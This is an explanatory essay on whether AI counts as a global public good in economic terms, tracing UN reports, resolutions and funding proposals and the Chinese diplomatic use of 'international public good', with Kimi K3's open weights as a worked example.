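# Is AI Itself a Global Public Good? The Competing Claims in UN and Chinese Diplomacy

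## What is a global public good, and which parts of AI fit the definition?

In economics, a global public good is something that benefits people in many countries, that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which people can't easily be excluded. A stable climate is a standard example. Diplomats and researchers now apply the term to artificial intelligence, but they disagree about what it should cover. One camp holds that AI itself is the public good and should be shared. *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, contrasts AI as "a strategic tool for monopoly and competition" with AI as a public good for all humanity, and favors the latter. The other camp holds that the public good is safety from AI, meaning protection against accidents and misuse that would cross borders,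 and that it may require companies or governments to withhold some capabilities. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) presents both ideas and develops the one about safety. The two can conflict, because publishing a powerful model for anyone to download spreads AI but may also spread the means of misusing it.

### The two tests

Both camps borrow the term from public economics, where a public good is both non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can feasibly prevent people from benefiting. In *Global Public Goods*, the economist Inge Kaul (2000) contrasts a piece of cake, which nobody else can enjoy once someone has eaten it, with a street sign, which does not wear out however many people look at it.

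Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition of a public good required only that it be non-rival. *Private Good, Externality, Public Good* quotes him as saying that each person's consumption of such a good "leads to no subtraction from any other". Richard Musgrave did much to add non-excludability in the 1960s, and textbooks now teach both properties. A good can have both, either one, or neither, so there are four kinds of goods. Most of the examples here come from Blomquist and colleagues.

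| | Someone can shut others out | Nobody can feasibly shut others out |
|---|---|---|
| **One use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a satellite network, an academic journal | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |
| **One use leaves less for others** | Private good: a sandwich, an oil reserve | Common-pool good: fish in the open ocean |

The word "global" adds a requirement about who benefits. Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern edited the 1999 volume for the UN Development Programme that set off much of the diplomatic interest in the idea. Long and Woolley (2009) report in *Global Public Goods* that the editors wanted the benefits to reach more than one group of countries, several and preferably all groups of people, and both present and future generations. Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* applies the two tests to countries. According to Anomaly's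 (2009) review, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, a benefit available to any country is available to people in all countries, and one country's consumption doesn't reduce what is left for others.

Some of the argument over whether AI is a public good is about how strict the definition should be. Kaul and her co-editors noticed that few goods pass both tests, and they let "public good" cover anything that passes at least one. By that standard a paid chatbot probably qualifies, and swimming pools and fisheries do too. If a good must pass both tests, the chatbot fails, because its provider can cut off a customer or a whole country. The strict standard is more useful here, since a term that covers both the climate and a swimming pool is too broad to help negotiators much.

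### Why markets undersupply public goods

Suppose ten countries would each gain $3 billion from a project that costs $20 billion. Together they gain $30 billion, so the project is worth doing. But no single country will spend twenty to gain three, and since nobody can shut a non-payer out, each government does best by waiting for the other nine to pay. Economists call this free riding. Samuelson expressed the efficient amount of a public good as a condition:

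MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here each MB is what one beneficiary would pay for one more unit, and MC is what that unit costs. A buyer who acts alone compares the cost only with their own MB, and so buys far too little.

The condition takes people's willingness to pay as given, a problem Kaul and Ronald Mendoza point out in a 2003 chapter that P2P Foundation's *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods* reproduces at length. In their hypothetical case, controlling HIV/AIDS worldwide would cost another $10 billion a year, but taxpayers would agree to only $2 billion. A budget of $2 billion could then count as optimal even though the epidemic would continue.

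Blomquist and colleagues see the same incentive in AI safety. A company pays for its own precautions, but much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing.

The problem with club goods is how to price them. When one more user costs the owner nothing, any price above zero excludes people the owner could have served for free, but a price of zero doesn't cover the cost of making the good. Long and Woolley cite the economist Larry Summers's argument that people produce too little knowledge when they can't exclude others from it, and that when they can, the public benefits too little from the knowledge that exists. An AI company that has spent heavily on training a model faces much the same problem.

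Global public goods tend to be undersupplied, but there are exceptions. If a good is worth more to one country than its full cost, that country may pay for it alone, and the rest of the world benefits too. Anomaly cites Barrett's example of a satellite positioning system.

### What a good is like, and who ought to have it

The economic definition describes a good's properties, but in politics people usually use "public good" to say who ought to have it. People's Daily contrasts public goods with monopoly, whereas an economist would contrast them with private goods. *Public AI* (2025), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, uses openness, governance and fit with public values, rather than rivalry, to place AI projects on a "gradient of publicness".

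Schooling can be private in one sense and public in the other. A classroom seat is rival, and a school can turn a child away, so schooling is by nature a private good. Yet many countries make basic education free, universal and compulsory, partly because they regard it as a right and partly because everyone gains from living among educated people. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2003) conclude more generally in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?* that what a society makes public "is often a matter of choice".

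"AI should be a public good" can be a sound demand even if AI is not one now. If anything, the demand makes sense only because AI isn't one, since people don't campaign for access to something everyone already has. But the demand cannot make additional users free to serve. One more pupil costs a school money, and one more user takes up chip time and electricity at a data centre. A government that makes this demand is asking someone to pay for the extra use, and it is fair to ask who.

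Something can also pass both economic tests and be harmful, because economists use "good" for any product or condition, whether or not people want it. They call harmful ones, such as air pollution, "public bads." Kaul and Mendoza list computer viruses among the things that have slipped into the public domain, and a published AI model that helped people make weapons would belong in the same category.

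Stretching the economic term to cover a moral aim can also weaken the case for that aim. Barrett argued that protecting human rights is a global public good because people everywhere suffer when they learn of abuses. Anomaly replied that, by this reasoning, covering up massacres might work as well as preventing them, and might cost less. Massacres are wrong because of what happens to the victims. Similarly, the reasons for giving poorer countries access to AI are fairness and development, and a false claim about rivalry does not strengthen the case.

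"Digital public good" is a separate term, a UN label for open software, data, models and content that meet set standards and help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a UN University report, examines what an AI system would need to qualify. No AI system had been certified as of June 2026. The label is based on open code, but an AI system also depends on training data and on the numbers the model has learned. In one of the report's forewords, Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring all of these to be fully open could invite misuse.

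Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, writes in another foreword that a system can have an open licence and still be out of reach for people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it. A health ministry could not tell from a certificate alone whether it could use the model.

### The parts of AI, one by one

Long and Woolley think "global public good" works better as rhetoric than as analysis, mainly because abstractions easily pass the tests for a public good: "The more abstract the conceptualization, the more public goods are evident." Everyone can have "health" at once, for example, but a surgeon cannot operate on two patients at the same time. The objection applies with some force to "AI", which is about as abstract as "health", so it helps to consider its parts separately.

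| Part of AI | Does one use leave less for others? | Can someone shut others out? | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | No | Public |
| Open weights | No | Hardly, though licences forbid some uses | Close to public |
| Hosted access | Only when the servers are busy | Yes | Club |
| Chips and electricity | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Data | No | Yes, until someone publishes it | Club, or public after publication |
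| Skills | A specialist's time, yes | Yes | Mostly private |
| Technical standards | No | Not if the text is free to use | Public |
| Safety knowledge | No | Yes, until someone publishes it | Club, or public after publication |

**Published research and technical standards** easily fit the definition. Any number of engineers can use a training method from a published paper, and the journal cannot withdraw that knowledge. Patents restore some exclusion, and a company can keep its findings to itself, so the classification covers only published research. Standards fit slightly better than papers, since a common format for labelling AI-generated images, for example, becomes more useful as more companies adopt it.

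**Open weights** are harder to classify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are stored in a file that can easily be copied. Once thousands of people hold copies, the developer cannot recall them. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a court can enforce it against a company with assets, but neither stops a downloaded copy from working. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) nonetheless classes frontier models, the most capable of their time, as impure public goods or club goods, on the ground that they are of no use without private computing power and energy.

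That objection succeeds if the tests apply to what people can actually get, but not if they apply only to the file, since a book is no less non-rival because the reader has to buy a lamp. Kaul and Mendoza, in the chapter on the P2P Foundation site, hold that actual access is what counts. They judged the internet to be only partly public because people needed to afford a computer and a telephone line. The file is close to a public good, but people have to buy the ability to use it.

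Most people use AI through **hosted access**, typing into a website or an app while the model stays on its provider's computers. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) calls language models "quasi-public goods" because they can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per user, while their owners can restrict access. Providers can indeed restrict access by charging, closing accounts or blocking countries. But "almost no extra cost" understates the cost of serving users, because every answer takes chip time and power. When the servers fill up, users wait or run into limits. Hosted access is therefore closer to a club good that can get crowded, like the swimming pool. *If open source is to win, it must go public* compares AI to a lighthouse that ship owners fund through "light dues", and adds that access to AI will depend on who collects the dues.

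**Chips and electricity** are almost purely private goods. A chip working on one person's request is not working on another's. Its owner can refuse to rent it, and a government can block its export. Blomquist and colleagues noted that US moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Public money can buy more machines and change who gets to use them, but it cannot make their use non-rival.

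**Data** can be owned like chips, but they resemble research in that using them doesn't use them up. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the usual market account treats data, models and computing power alike as private goods. That describes ownership well enough, but a dataset can be reused any number of times, while an hour of chip time can be used only once. This makes open data a workable policy, whereas giving away electricity would require a very large budget. Copying personal records can still harm the people they describe, even though the records remain intact. Garrido-Merchán is interested in an alternative to both markets and state regulators, in which the communities that produce and depend on such resources govern them together.

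**Skills**, like education, have both public and private elements. A free online course is non-rival, but a trained engineer's working time is rival, and an employer abroad can hire her away. Kaul and Mendoza list basic education three times in their scheme, as a private asset of the educated person, a service open to all, and a boost to national productivity. Capacity-building, the UN's term for work that includes training people in developing countries to use and govern AI, produces much the same mix of public and private benefits.

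**Safety knowledge**, like other research, becomes a public good when it is published. A technique for catching a model in deception doesn't qualify while it is secret. But sharing safety work may also share capabilities, because some of it makes models more capable or needs very capable models to carry out. Blomquist and colleagues call this safety-capability entanglement.

Knowledge about safety is also distinct from safety itself. A low risk of a worldwide AI disaster protects people whether or not they helped to pay for it, and it clearly meets both tests for a public good. Long and Woolley would reply that any condition of a whole system is public by definition, and that the concrete things that produce it are less public. Inspections, for example, are rival, because an inspector can visit only one data centre at a time. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to "AI for humanity".

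### Kimi K3, a worked example

Kimi K3 is a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, and whose weights it published later that month. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and the company trained it to work with most of them stored at four bits each. The size of the file follows:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

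An accelerator, the specialised chip that runs such models, commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone require eighteen accelerators. The published download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and requires twenty. The extra size probably comes from scaling factors stored beside the weights and from parts of the model kept at higher precision.

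Loading only part of the model does not help much. K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", blocks of the network, and only 16 of them process any given fragment of text. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next fragment may need a different 16, so all 896 have to be ready. The machines also need working memory for every conversation in progress, so each additional user leaves less available. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficient operation.

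If a ministry in Nairobi downloads K3, a ministry in Lima can still download the same complete file. Moonshot loses nothing and cannot delete Nairobi's copy. But while the 64 accelerators serve Nairobi, they do not serve Lima, and if chips are scarce, Nairobi's order may lengthen Lima's wait.

The licence also adds some exclusion. The terms on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, let anyone copy, run and alter the model free of charge, but businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. A ministry that runs K3 for its own staff needs no agreement. The threshold applies to almost every cloud platform that resells models, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*.

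A ministry without 64 accelerators can rent hosted access instead. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $15 per million output tokens. That ministry uses the same weights as Nairobi, but the provider can end its access.

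## What do UN reports and resolutions say should be shared?

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and included Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology. They published an interim report that December and a final one, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the following September. Governments then took up parts of the final report in a negotiated agreement and in General Assembly resolutions. The report's main text does not call AI itself a public good.

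### What each phrase refers to

The Advisory Body did use the vocabulary of public goods, but mostly for other things.

| Phrase | What the Advisory Body applied it to |
|---|---|
| "Global public good" | Scientific knowledge about AI that countries pool |
| "The public good" | The general welfare, as the purpose of research and of AI's benefits |
| "Public interest" | The standard for governing AI; also a type of project, such as flood forecasting |
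| "Data commons" | Training data that many developers can use |
| "Data and AI commons" | Models that several parties train together on pooled data |

Pooled knowledge here means a shared account of what AI systems can do, what risks they carry and what remains uncertain. Like other published research, it is a public good and prone to free riding. The Advisory Body wanted it partly because companies with expensive laboratories know far more about AI than most of the states that must regulate them.

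"Public interest" is a weaker phrase. The second of the interim report's five guiding principles is that governments should govern AI in the public interest. A state can regulate a private electricity company in the public interest without giving anyone free electricity. All five principles are about governance, including who takes part in it, which laws anchor it, and how it fits with rules on data. The first, which calls for governance "by and for the benefit of all", comes closest to a claim about distribution, but it does not specify who owns AI or who pays to use it.

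The passage on a "data and AI commons" goes furthest toward treating AI as something to share. Its example is the effect of climate change on health. Countries would pool disease and weather records in a way that protects privacy, and researchers would use the combined data to train models for a specific public purpose, forecasting health crises. Elsewhere the Advisory Body asked for "a set of shared resources", including open models, so that all countries could take part in developing AI, but it did not ask companies to hand over their flagship products. It also hoped for a marketplace in which models, data and infrastructure would be interoperable, well governed and trustworthy, and a public good would not need a marketplace.

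### What the Advisory Body wanted to share

Three of its seven recommendations concern spreading the benefits of AI, and they respond more to a lack of machines and skills than to a lack of models. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, though this is only a rough proxy because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. In August 2024 the UN asked experts what holds poorer countries back in using AI, and about 70 rated a list of thirteen obstacles. Poor infrastructure came first, lack of computing power second, and lack of access to existing models eighth. Kimi K3 fits that ranking well, since a ministry can get the file for free but would still have to obtain the 64 accelerators to run it.

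The first proposal was a capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres, with at least one or two in each region. Researchers and social entrepreneurs could use the centres' trainers, computing time and training data, test their ideas in a safe environment, and apply for fellowships at universities and companies. The members partly modelled the network on CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries share one set of very expensive machines, but wanted a "distributed" version spread over many countries. They also noted that computing capacity can lie idle or go out of date quickly, so linking machines for time-sharing would make better use of existing capacity.

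The second was a global fund for AI, whose purpose was to "put a floor under the AI divide". The Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, counting gifts in kind such as cheap computing time from companies. It put this at less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. One of its own footnotes shows how far the money would go. A company in the Global South had spent $70 million on renting chips for a single three-month training run of a language model. At that price the lower estimate buys five runs a year and the upper one fourteen, with nothing left over for teaching anybody. (Buying the chips would have cost the company far less than renting them.)

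The fund was meant to support small and medium-sized models, for instance to train farmers in their own language, and to pay for curating good datasets where no business has a reason to do it. It was not meant for frontier models. The members wrote that they could not promise access to computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. Users would share the machines by the hour and pay "reasonable usage fees" toward running costs.

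The third proposal, a global framework for AI training data, would produce model contracts and common definitions but create no new rights over data. Its tools include data trusts and "well-governed global marketplaces" for anonymised data. In a data trust, people or organisations place their data under trustees, who decide who may use it and for what.

Hardly any of this is a public good in the economic sense. A time-share with fees is a club good, and so is a data trust, since its trustees can refuse access. Only the open models, the published datasets and some of the teaching material come close. The Advisory Body based its case on fairness and the benefits to donors. It argued that working together on AI builds habits of cooperation, that countries with different regulations would have a reason to agree on common templates, and that richer economies would gain from a wider pool of talent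 and data. These benefits are real, but every rich country would receive them whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

### What it proposed for managing risk

Three other recommendations deal with knowledge and rules. An international scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, and special reports when new dangers appeared. Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue, where they could voluntarily report serious AI incidents. One meeting might focus mainly on opportunities and the other on risks. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards. By mid-2024 the main international bodies had adopted 117 AI standards but had not agreed on what "fairness" or "safety" meant. The seventh recommendation was a small office in the UN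 Secretariat to support the rest.

None of these would oblige anyone to hold anything back. The Advisory Body considered recommending a stronger institution, an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided against it. It concluded that its consultations had not justified such an agency and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It named developments that might justify reconsidering: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, signs of "superintelligence", or the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state. It also admitted that a response that waits for the threat to appear may come too late.

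One precedent in that discussion is the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which countries get help with peaceful nuclear power in return for guarantees that they will not turn it into weapons. The Advisory Body thought the comparison useful but limited, because nuclear weapons are costly to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material. The body expected AI weapons to be inexpensive and easy to hide, and companies hold many of the most powerful systems.

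The report should reconcile its two halves when it discusses open models, since nobody can recall published weights. The members sought a middle way. They described openness as a spectrum, wanted developers to disclose training data as well as weights, and recommended "meaningful openness" suited to each use. They left the harder question of how far openness should go to others. The proposed scientific panel would work out a graded approach, and policy workshops could discuss the "limits (if any)" of open-source approaches to the most advanced AI.

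The discussion also makes the more basic mistake of confusing open-source models with hosted access. At one point it describes most open-source models as available through programming interfaces, with the original code unshared. A government that relied on this account could think it had secured an open model when it could only use one hosted by someone else.

The Advisory Body made the plainest call for withholding AI in a passage about armed conflict. It urged states to control powerful, potentially autonomous AI systems from development to decommissioning, to keep them from criminals and terrorists. It also called for red lines that would make some uses unlawful, including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously.

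### What governments agreed to

The members of the Advisory Body spoke only for themselves, but governments negotiated the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is not legally binding, and it applies only outside the military domain, so it leaves out the area where the Advisory Body had been firmest about withholding. In its opening, governments resolve to close digital divides between and within countries, and they recognise that emerging technologies bring new possibilities and new risks, "some of which are not yet fully known".

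The Compact goes further on public goods than the experts did. It counts open AI models among "digital public goods", along with open software, data, standards and content, provided they respect privacy and other applicable law and do no harm. This is the closest governments at the UN have come to calling AI a public good, and it applies only to open models and uses a separate UN label. The no-harm condition could matter a great deal, but the Compact does not say who decides whether a model meets it. Certification might have settled that question, but no AI system had yet been certified.

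Two earlier resolutions show how each of the leading AI powers preferred to frame AI. The United States led resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted unanimously in March 2024 under the title "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". In that title, safety is part of the description of the AI that the Assembly wants to spread. The resolution also calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law or that put those rights at undue risk. This restricts how AI is used, but a developer could publish almost any model without violating it.

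China followed in July by leading resolution 78/311, "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence". It focuses on skills, infrastructure and technology for developing countries, and calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which can also be read as a complaint about American export controls. The American and Chinese resolutions differ in emphasis. The American text also has a good deal about helping developing countries, the Chinese text also refers to safe and trustworthy AI throughout, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Neither resolution is binding or requires states to pay for anything or hold back a model, which makes unanimity easier.

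In the Compact, governments also agreed to set up the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. At the start of 2025, Guterres urged the Assembly to move ahead with both. IISD, which reports on UN negotiations, listed equal access to the latest AI "knowledge and insights" among his priorities for the year. He was calling for equal access to knowledge about AI, as the Advisory Body's report had.

In August 2025, Resolution 79/325 set the panel's size at 40 members serving in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country, and required its yearly summary to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would meet once a year. Its agenda includes, in no order of priority, safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights, and the development of open-source software and open AI models.

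### The money

The proposed fund got less support from governments than the panel did. The Advisory Body had recommended that the UN create a fund, but governments instead asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the recommendation into account, in a passage of the Compact that appears on the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page. Because the financing would be voluntary, no government would be obliged to contribute.

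The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Guterres delivered that July, compares the need for money with the supply and reviews ways to raise more. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* gives the paper's aim as a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country, which is the same as the Advisory Body's floor. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target for a global fund at $3 billion and said that AI must belong to everyone.

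No confirmed pledge to the fund is known. The UN's tracking page lists the first milestone for this part of the Compact, the submission of the report, as "Completed".

Older UN funds give some idea of how much voluntary giving might raise. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports the Sustainable Development Goals generally, received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023, according to the UN Advisory Body's report. At that rate it would take 52 years to collect $3 billion. Private companies had given that fund $83,155 since 2017, and its digital transformation programme had paid for one project, worth $250,000. By contrast, a World Bank partnership had put $10.7 billion into digital development, such as broadband and public data systems, in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022. Governments will evidently finance digital infrastructure on a large scale through a development bank. A new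 UN fund with no assessed contributions is a much less promising way to raise money, and its voluntary design encourages free riding.

### The panel and the Dialogue in 2026

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. By the summer they had released a preliminary assessment. According to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation, they wrote that AI could speed up progress in health, education, food security and climate action, and warned of risks if it advanced without internationally agreed governance. When the assessment was released, Guterres told governments not to delay, arguing that the longer AI develops without shared rules, the less influence governments and people will have over the outcome.

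The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the same month in which governments founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on China's initiative. Within two years of the final report, the UN therefore had its panel, its dialogue, and an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies with a wider remit than the AI office the experts had proposed. These produce knowledge and discussion at little cost. The panel's assessment is also the one item on the Advisory Body's list that is clearly a global public good. A ministry in a poor country can now consult it alongside everyone else, though it still has to find its own computers.

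### Does the UN rank access against safety?

The UN texts list both wider access and lower risk as aims, and don't rank them. This is partly ordinary diplomacy, since a resolution that the United States and China can both sponsor is unlikely to contain a sentence that puts either at a disadvantage. It also reflects how the Advisory Body thought about risk. The Body sorted risks by who might suffer them, and its list of economic risks includes "underuse of AI" and, right after it, overuse. On that view, a clinic that lacks a useful diagnostic tool suffers a harm from AI, just as a patient misdiagnosed by such a tool does. Wider access then counts as a way to reduce risk, so the texts hardly consider whether one aim should be traded against the other.

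Experts surveyed by the UN in May 2024 took a similar view. Of 348 respondents, 74% were concerned or very concerned about inequalities such as the concentration of wealth and power. Fewer than half were that concerned about AI systems acting in unintended ways. The survey predates the wide use of AI agents, and the results might well be different today.

For most of what the Advisory Body wanted to spread, it is enough to list both aims. A small model that answers farmers' questions in their own language raises few security worries, and the fund would have paid for safety testing as well as computing time. The sharing proposals cover systems well below the frontier, partly because frontier systems were too expensive, and at that level the two aims seldom conflict.

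The Compact's support for open models has no such limit and covers models of any size, including one capable enough to help its users break into computer networks. A developer could cite the Compact to justify publishing such a model's weights, because it counts open models as digital public goods. A critic could respond that the Compact also requires digital public goods to do no harm. The UN has given nobody the authority to settle that argument. The Advisory Body left the limits of openness for the panel and the Dialogue to work out, but the panel may not prescribe policy.

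## What does China mean by calling AI an international public good?

Chinese leaders make three claims when they call AI a public good. The first is that AI itself is or should become an international public good, which the UN's advisers did not say. The second is that China provides other countries with international public goods relating to AI, and the third is that WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, is such a good. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. China could give the world excellent technical standards while its companies charged for every model.

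### The wording from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Xi Jinping, China's president, announced a set of proposals on AI at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of railways, ports and other projects abroad. Less than a week later, China's Permanent Mission to the UN sent them to Guterres in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The text of the proposals, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not include the phrase "public good", but it contains much of the reasoning China later used. China called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and for AI technologies to be available under open-source terms. It objected to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

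In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI "can be an international public good that benefits humanity". The translation comes from the American think tank CSIS's bilingual edition of the official report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*. In the same speech, Xi wanted China to "take the lead and gain an advantage" in AI and to master high-end chips and basic software. He described AI as both a strategic tool for competition and a public good, while People's Daily would later present it as one or the other.

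Premier Li Qiang said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 that AI "should become" an international public good, according to *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (Wang and Gong, 2025). The conference issued an action plan the same day. The official English version, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as an international public good. The Chinese wording is only that AI "can also be" one (也可以是), and the translation by the newsletter Sinocism (2025) keeps that qualification.

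Chinese statements still vary between calling AI a global public good and saying it should become one. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a briefing that AI "is a global public good", according to *Toward a Shared Future* by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. In September 2025, Xi wrote to a technology fair in Chongqing that AI "should be" one, as *Global cooperation in AI highlighted* (Cao, Tan and Deng, 2025) reported. By June 2026, a research centre at Fudan University was still hoping that AI "truly becomes" one, in CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

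The meaning of the claim depends on its verb. To say that AI "is" an international public good is a description, and it is false of much of AI. To say that AI "can be" one is true of some parts, and to say that it "should become" one is a demand. Critics who cite the action plan to attack the "is" version are mostly attacking the plan's English translation.

The second claim is that China "is always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". Xi (2026) made it in his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* on 17 July 2026, again at the Shanghai conference. He gave four examples: the China-led UN resolution on capacity-building, an action plan on the same subject, an initiative for international cooperation on using AI across the economy, and the proposal for WAICO. All four are texts or institutions. Earlier in the speech Xi urged everyone to encourage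 open source, but he did not list China's open models among the goods it provides. After the four examples, he promised training places and other help for developing countries.

The Chinese government made the third claim when it proposed WAICO in July 2025, saying it hoped the organisation would serve "as an important international public good" (作为重要的国际公共产品). China Daily's vocabulary column, *每日一词* (2025), reproduces the Chinese wording, but Xinhua's English report, *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), omits the label. At the November 2025 summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, Xi instead said he hoped the organisation would *provide* public goods on AI through cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards (*Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, 2025).

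Xi's version is easier to defend. Membership of an organisation is closer to a club good, because governments can refuse to join and the organisation can refuse to admit them. But if WAICO published a useful technical standard, engineers in non-member countries could use it too. In their 1999 volume, Kaul and her co-editors called international agreements and institutions "intermediate" public goods, because they help to produce final ones, such as peace or a stable climate. The value of an intermediate good depends entirely on what it helps to produce.

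*Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), an August 2026 article in People's Daily, combines all three claims. Xue Lan is a dean at Tsinghua University, and Chen Ying works at a research centre on Xi's political thought. They sort China's contributions into four kinds of public good: approaches to governance, open-source technology, institutions such as WAICO, and capacity-building. The open-source category includes open models such as Kimi K3, which were missing from Xi's list.

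| Claim | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| AI can be, should become or is an international public good | Xi (April and September 2025), Li and the foreign ministry (July 2025), People's Daily (August 2026) |
| China provides international public goods relating to AI | Xi (July 2026), Xue and Chen (August 2026) |
| WAICO is an international public good | The Chinese government (July 2025), Xue and Chen (August 2026) |

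### A good or a product

The Chinese term in all these texts is 国际公共产品, *guoji gonggong chanpin*. *Guoji* means international, *gonggong* means public, and *chanpin* is the everyday word for a product. *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025), an article on the technology site Pandaily, translates *chanpin* as both "product" and "good". It says Li wants AI to be an "international public product", but calls the proposed organisation an "important international public good".

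"Public good" is a correct translation of *gonggong chanpin*, the term Chinese economists use for Samuelson's concept. But the two terms have different connotations for non-economists. In English, "the public good" also means the general welfare, which is how the UN's Advisory Body used it, so "AI is a public good" can sound like a moral statement. Chinese has other words for the general welfare, and *chanpin* ("product") implies a maker and a supplier. That may be why Chinese officials so readily speak of their country *providing* public goods and count a plan or an organisation as one.

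Translators also switch between "international" and "global". Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) uses "global public good" for the April 2025 speech, while the CSIS edition uses "international". The difference might matter to an economist, because an international public good could serve just a few neighbouring countries. Chinese officials do not seem to intend a distinction.

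China's meaning is fairly practical. One short commentary in the *Forum* on Xi's April 2025 speech, published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, connected the phrase with China's growing commitment to build technical capacity in the Global South and share what it knows about governance. That describes an aid programme, and the four examples Xi gave in 2026 fit the description well.

### What a leading power supplies

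Chinese officials used the term "international public good" long before they applied it to AI. When the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in Beijing in January 2016, Xi said the bank would help China provide more international public goods. Officials have since applied the term to the Belt and Road and to two sets of diplomatic proposals that Xi launched, the Global Development Initiative in 2021 and the Global Security Initiative in 2022.

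Much of what China calls a public good fails the economic tests, because a bank cannot lend the same money to two borrowers at once and a port can turn a ship away. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in June 2026, introduces China as "a provider of public goods" and then lists very different contributions, including more than 50,000 UN peacekeepers sent abroad over the years and more than 130,000 freight-train journeys between China and Europe. Peace is close to a public good, but space on a freight train is not, because it is sold to customers.

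This usage owes less to Samuelson than to the idea that powerful countries have a duty to supply what the world needs. The best-known version comes from the American economic historian Charles Kindleberger. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he blamed the depth and length of the 1930s slump on the lack of a country that would stabilize the world economy. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was not yet willing. Such a country would have kept its market open to goods that nobody else wanted, continued lending abroad when private investors stopped, and supplied cash in a financial panic.

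Kindleberger later described this kind of stability as an international public good. No world government can tax countries to pay for it, so other countries can free-ride on the one that supplies it. Kindleberger thought the leading power should accept this, and he preferred to call its role leadership rather than hegemony.

In 2017 the political scientist Joseph Nye warned of a "Kindleberger trap", in which a rising China would repeat the American mistake of the 1930s by contributing too little to global public goods. The white paper reads like a reply to that warning. In it, the Chinese government complains that "a certain major power" has left international organisations and cut their funding, and says that China pays its UN dues in full and covered over 20% of the regular budget in 2025. But the government rejects Kindleberger's conclusion that one country has to lead. It insists on the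 equality of sovereign states, opposes dominance by a few of them, and still describes China as the largest developing country.

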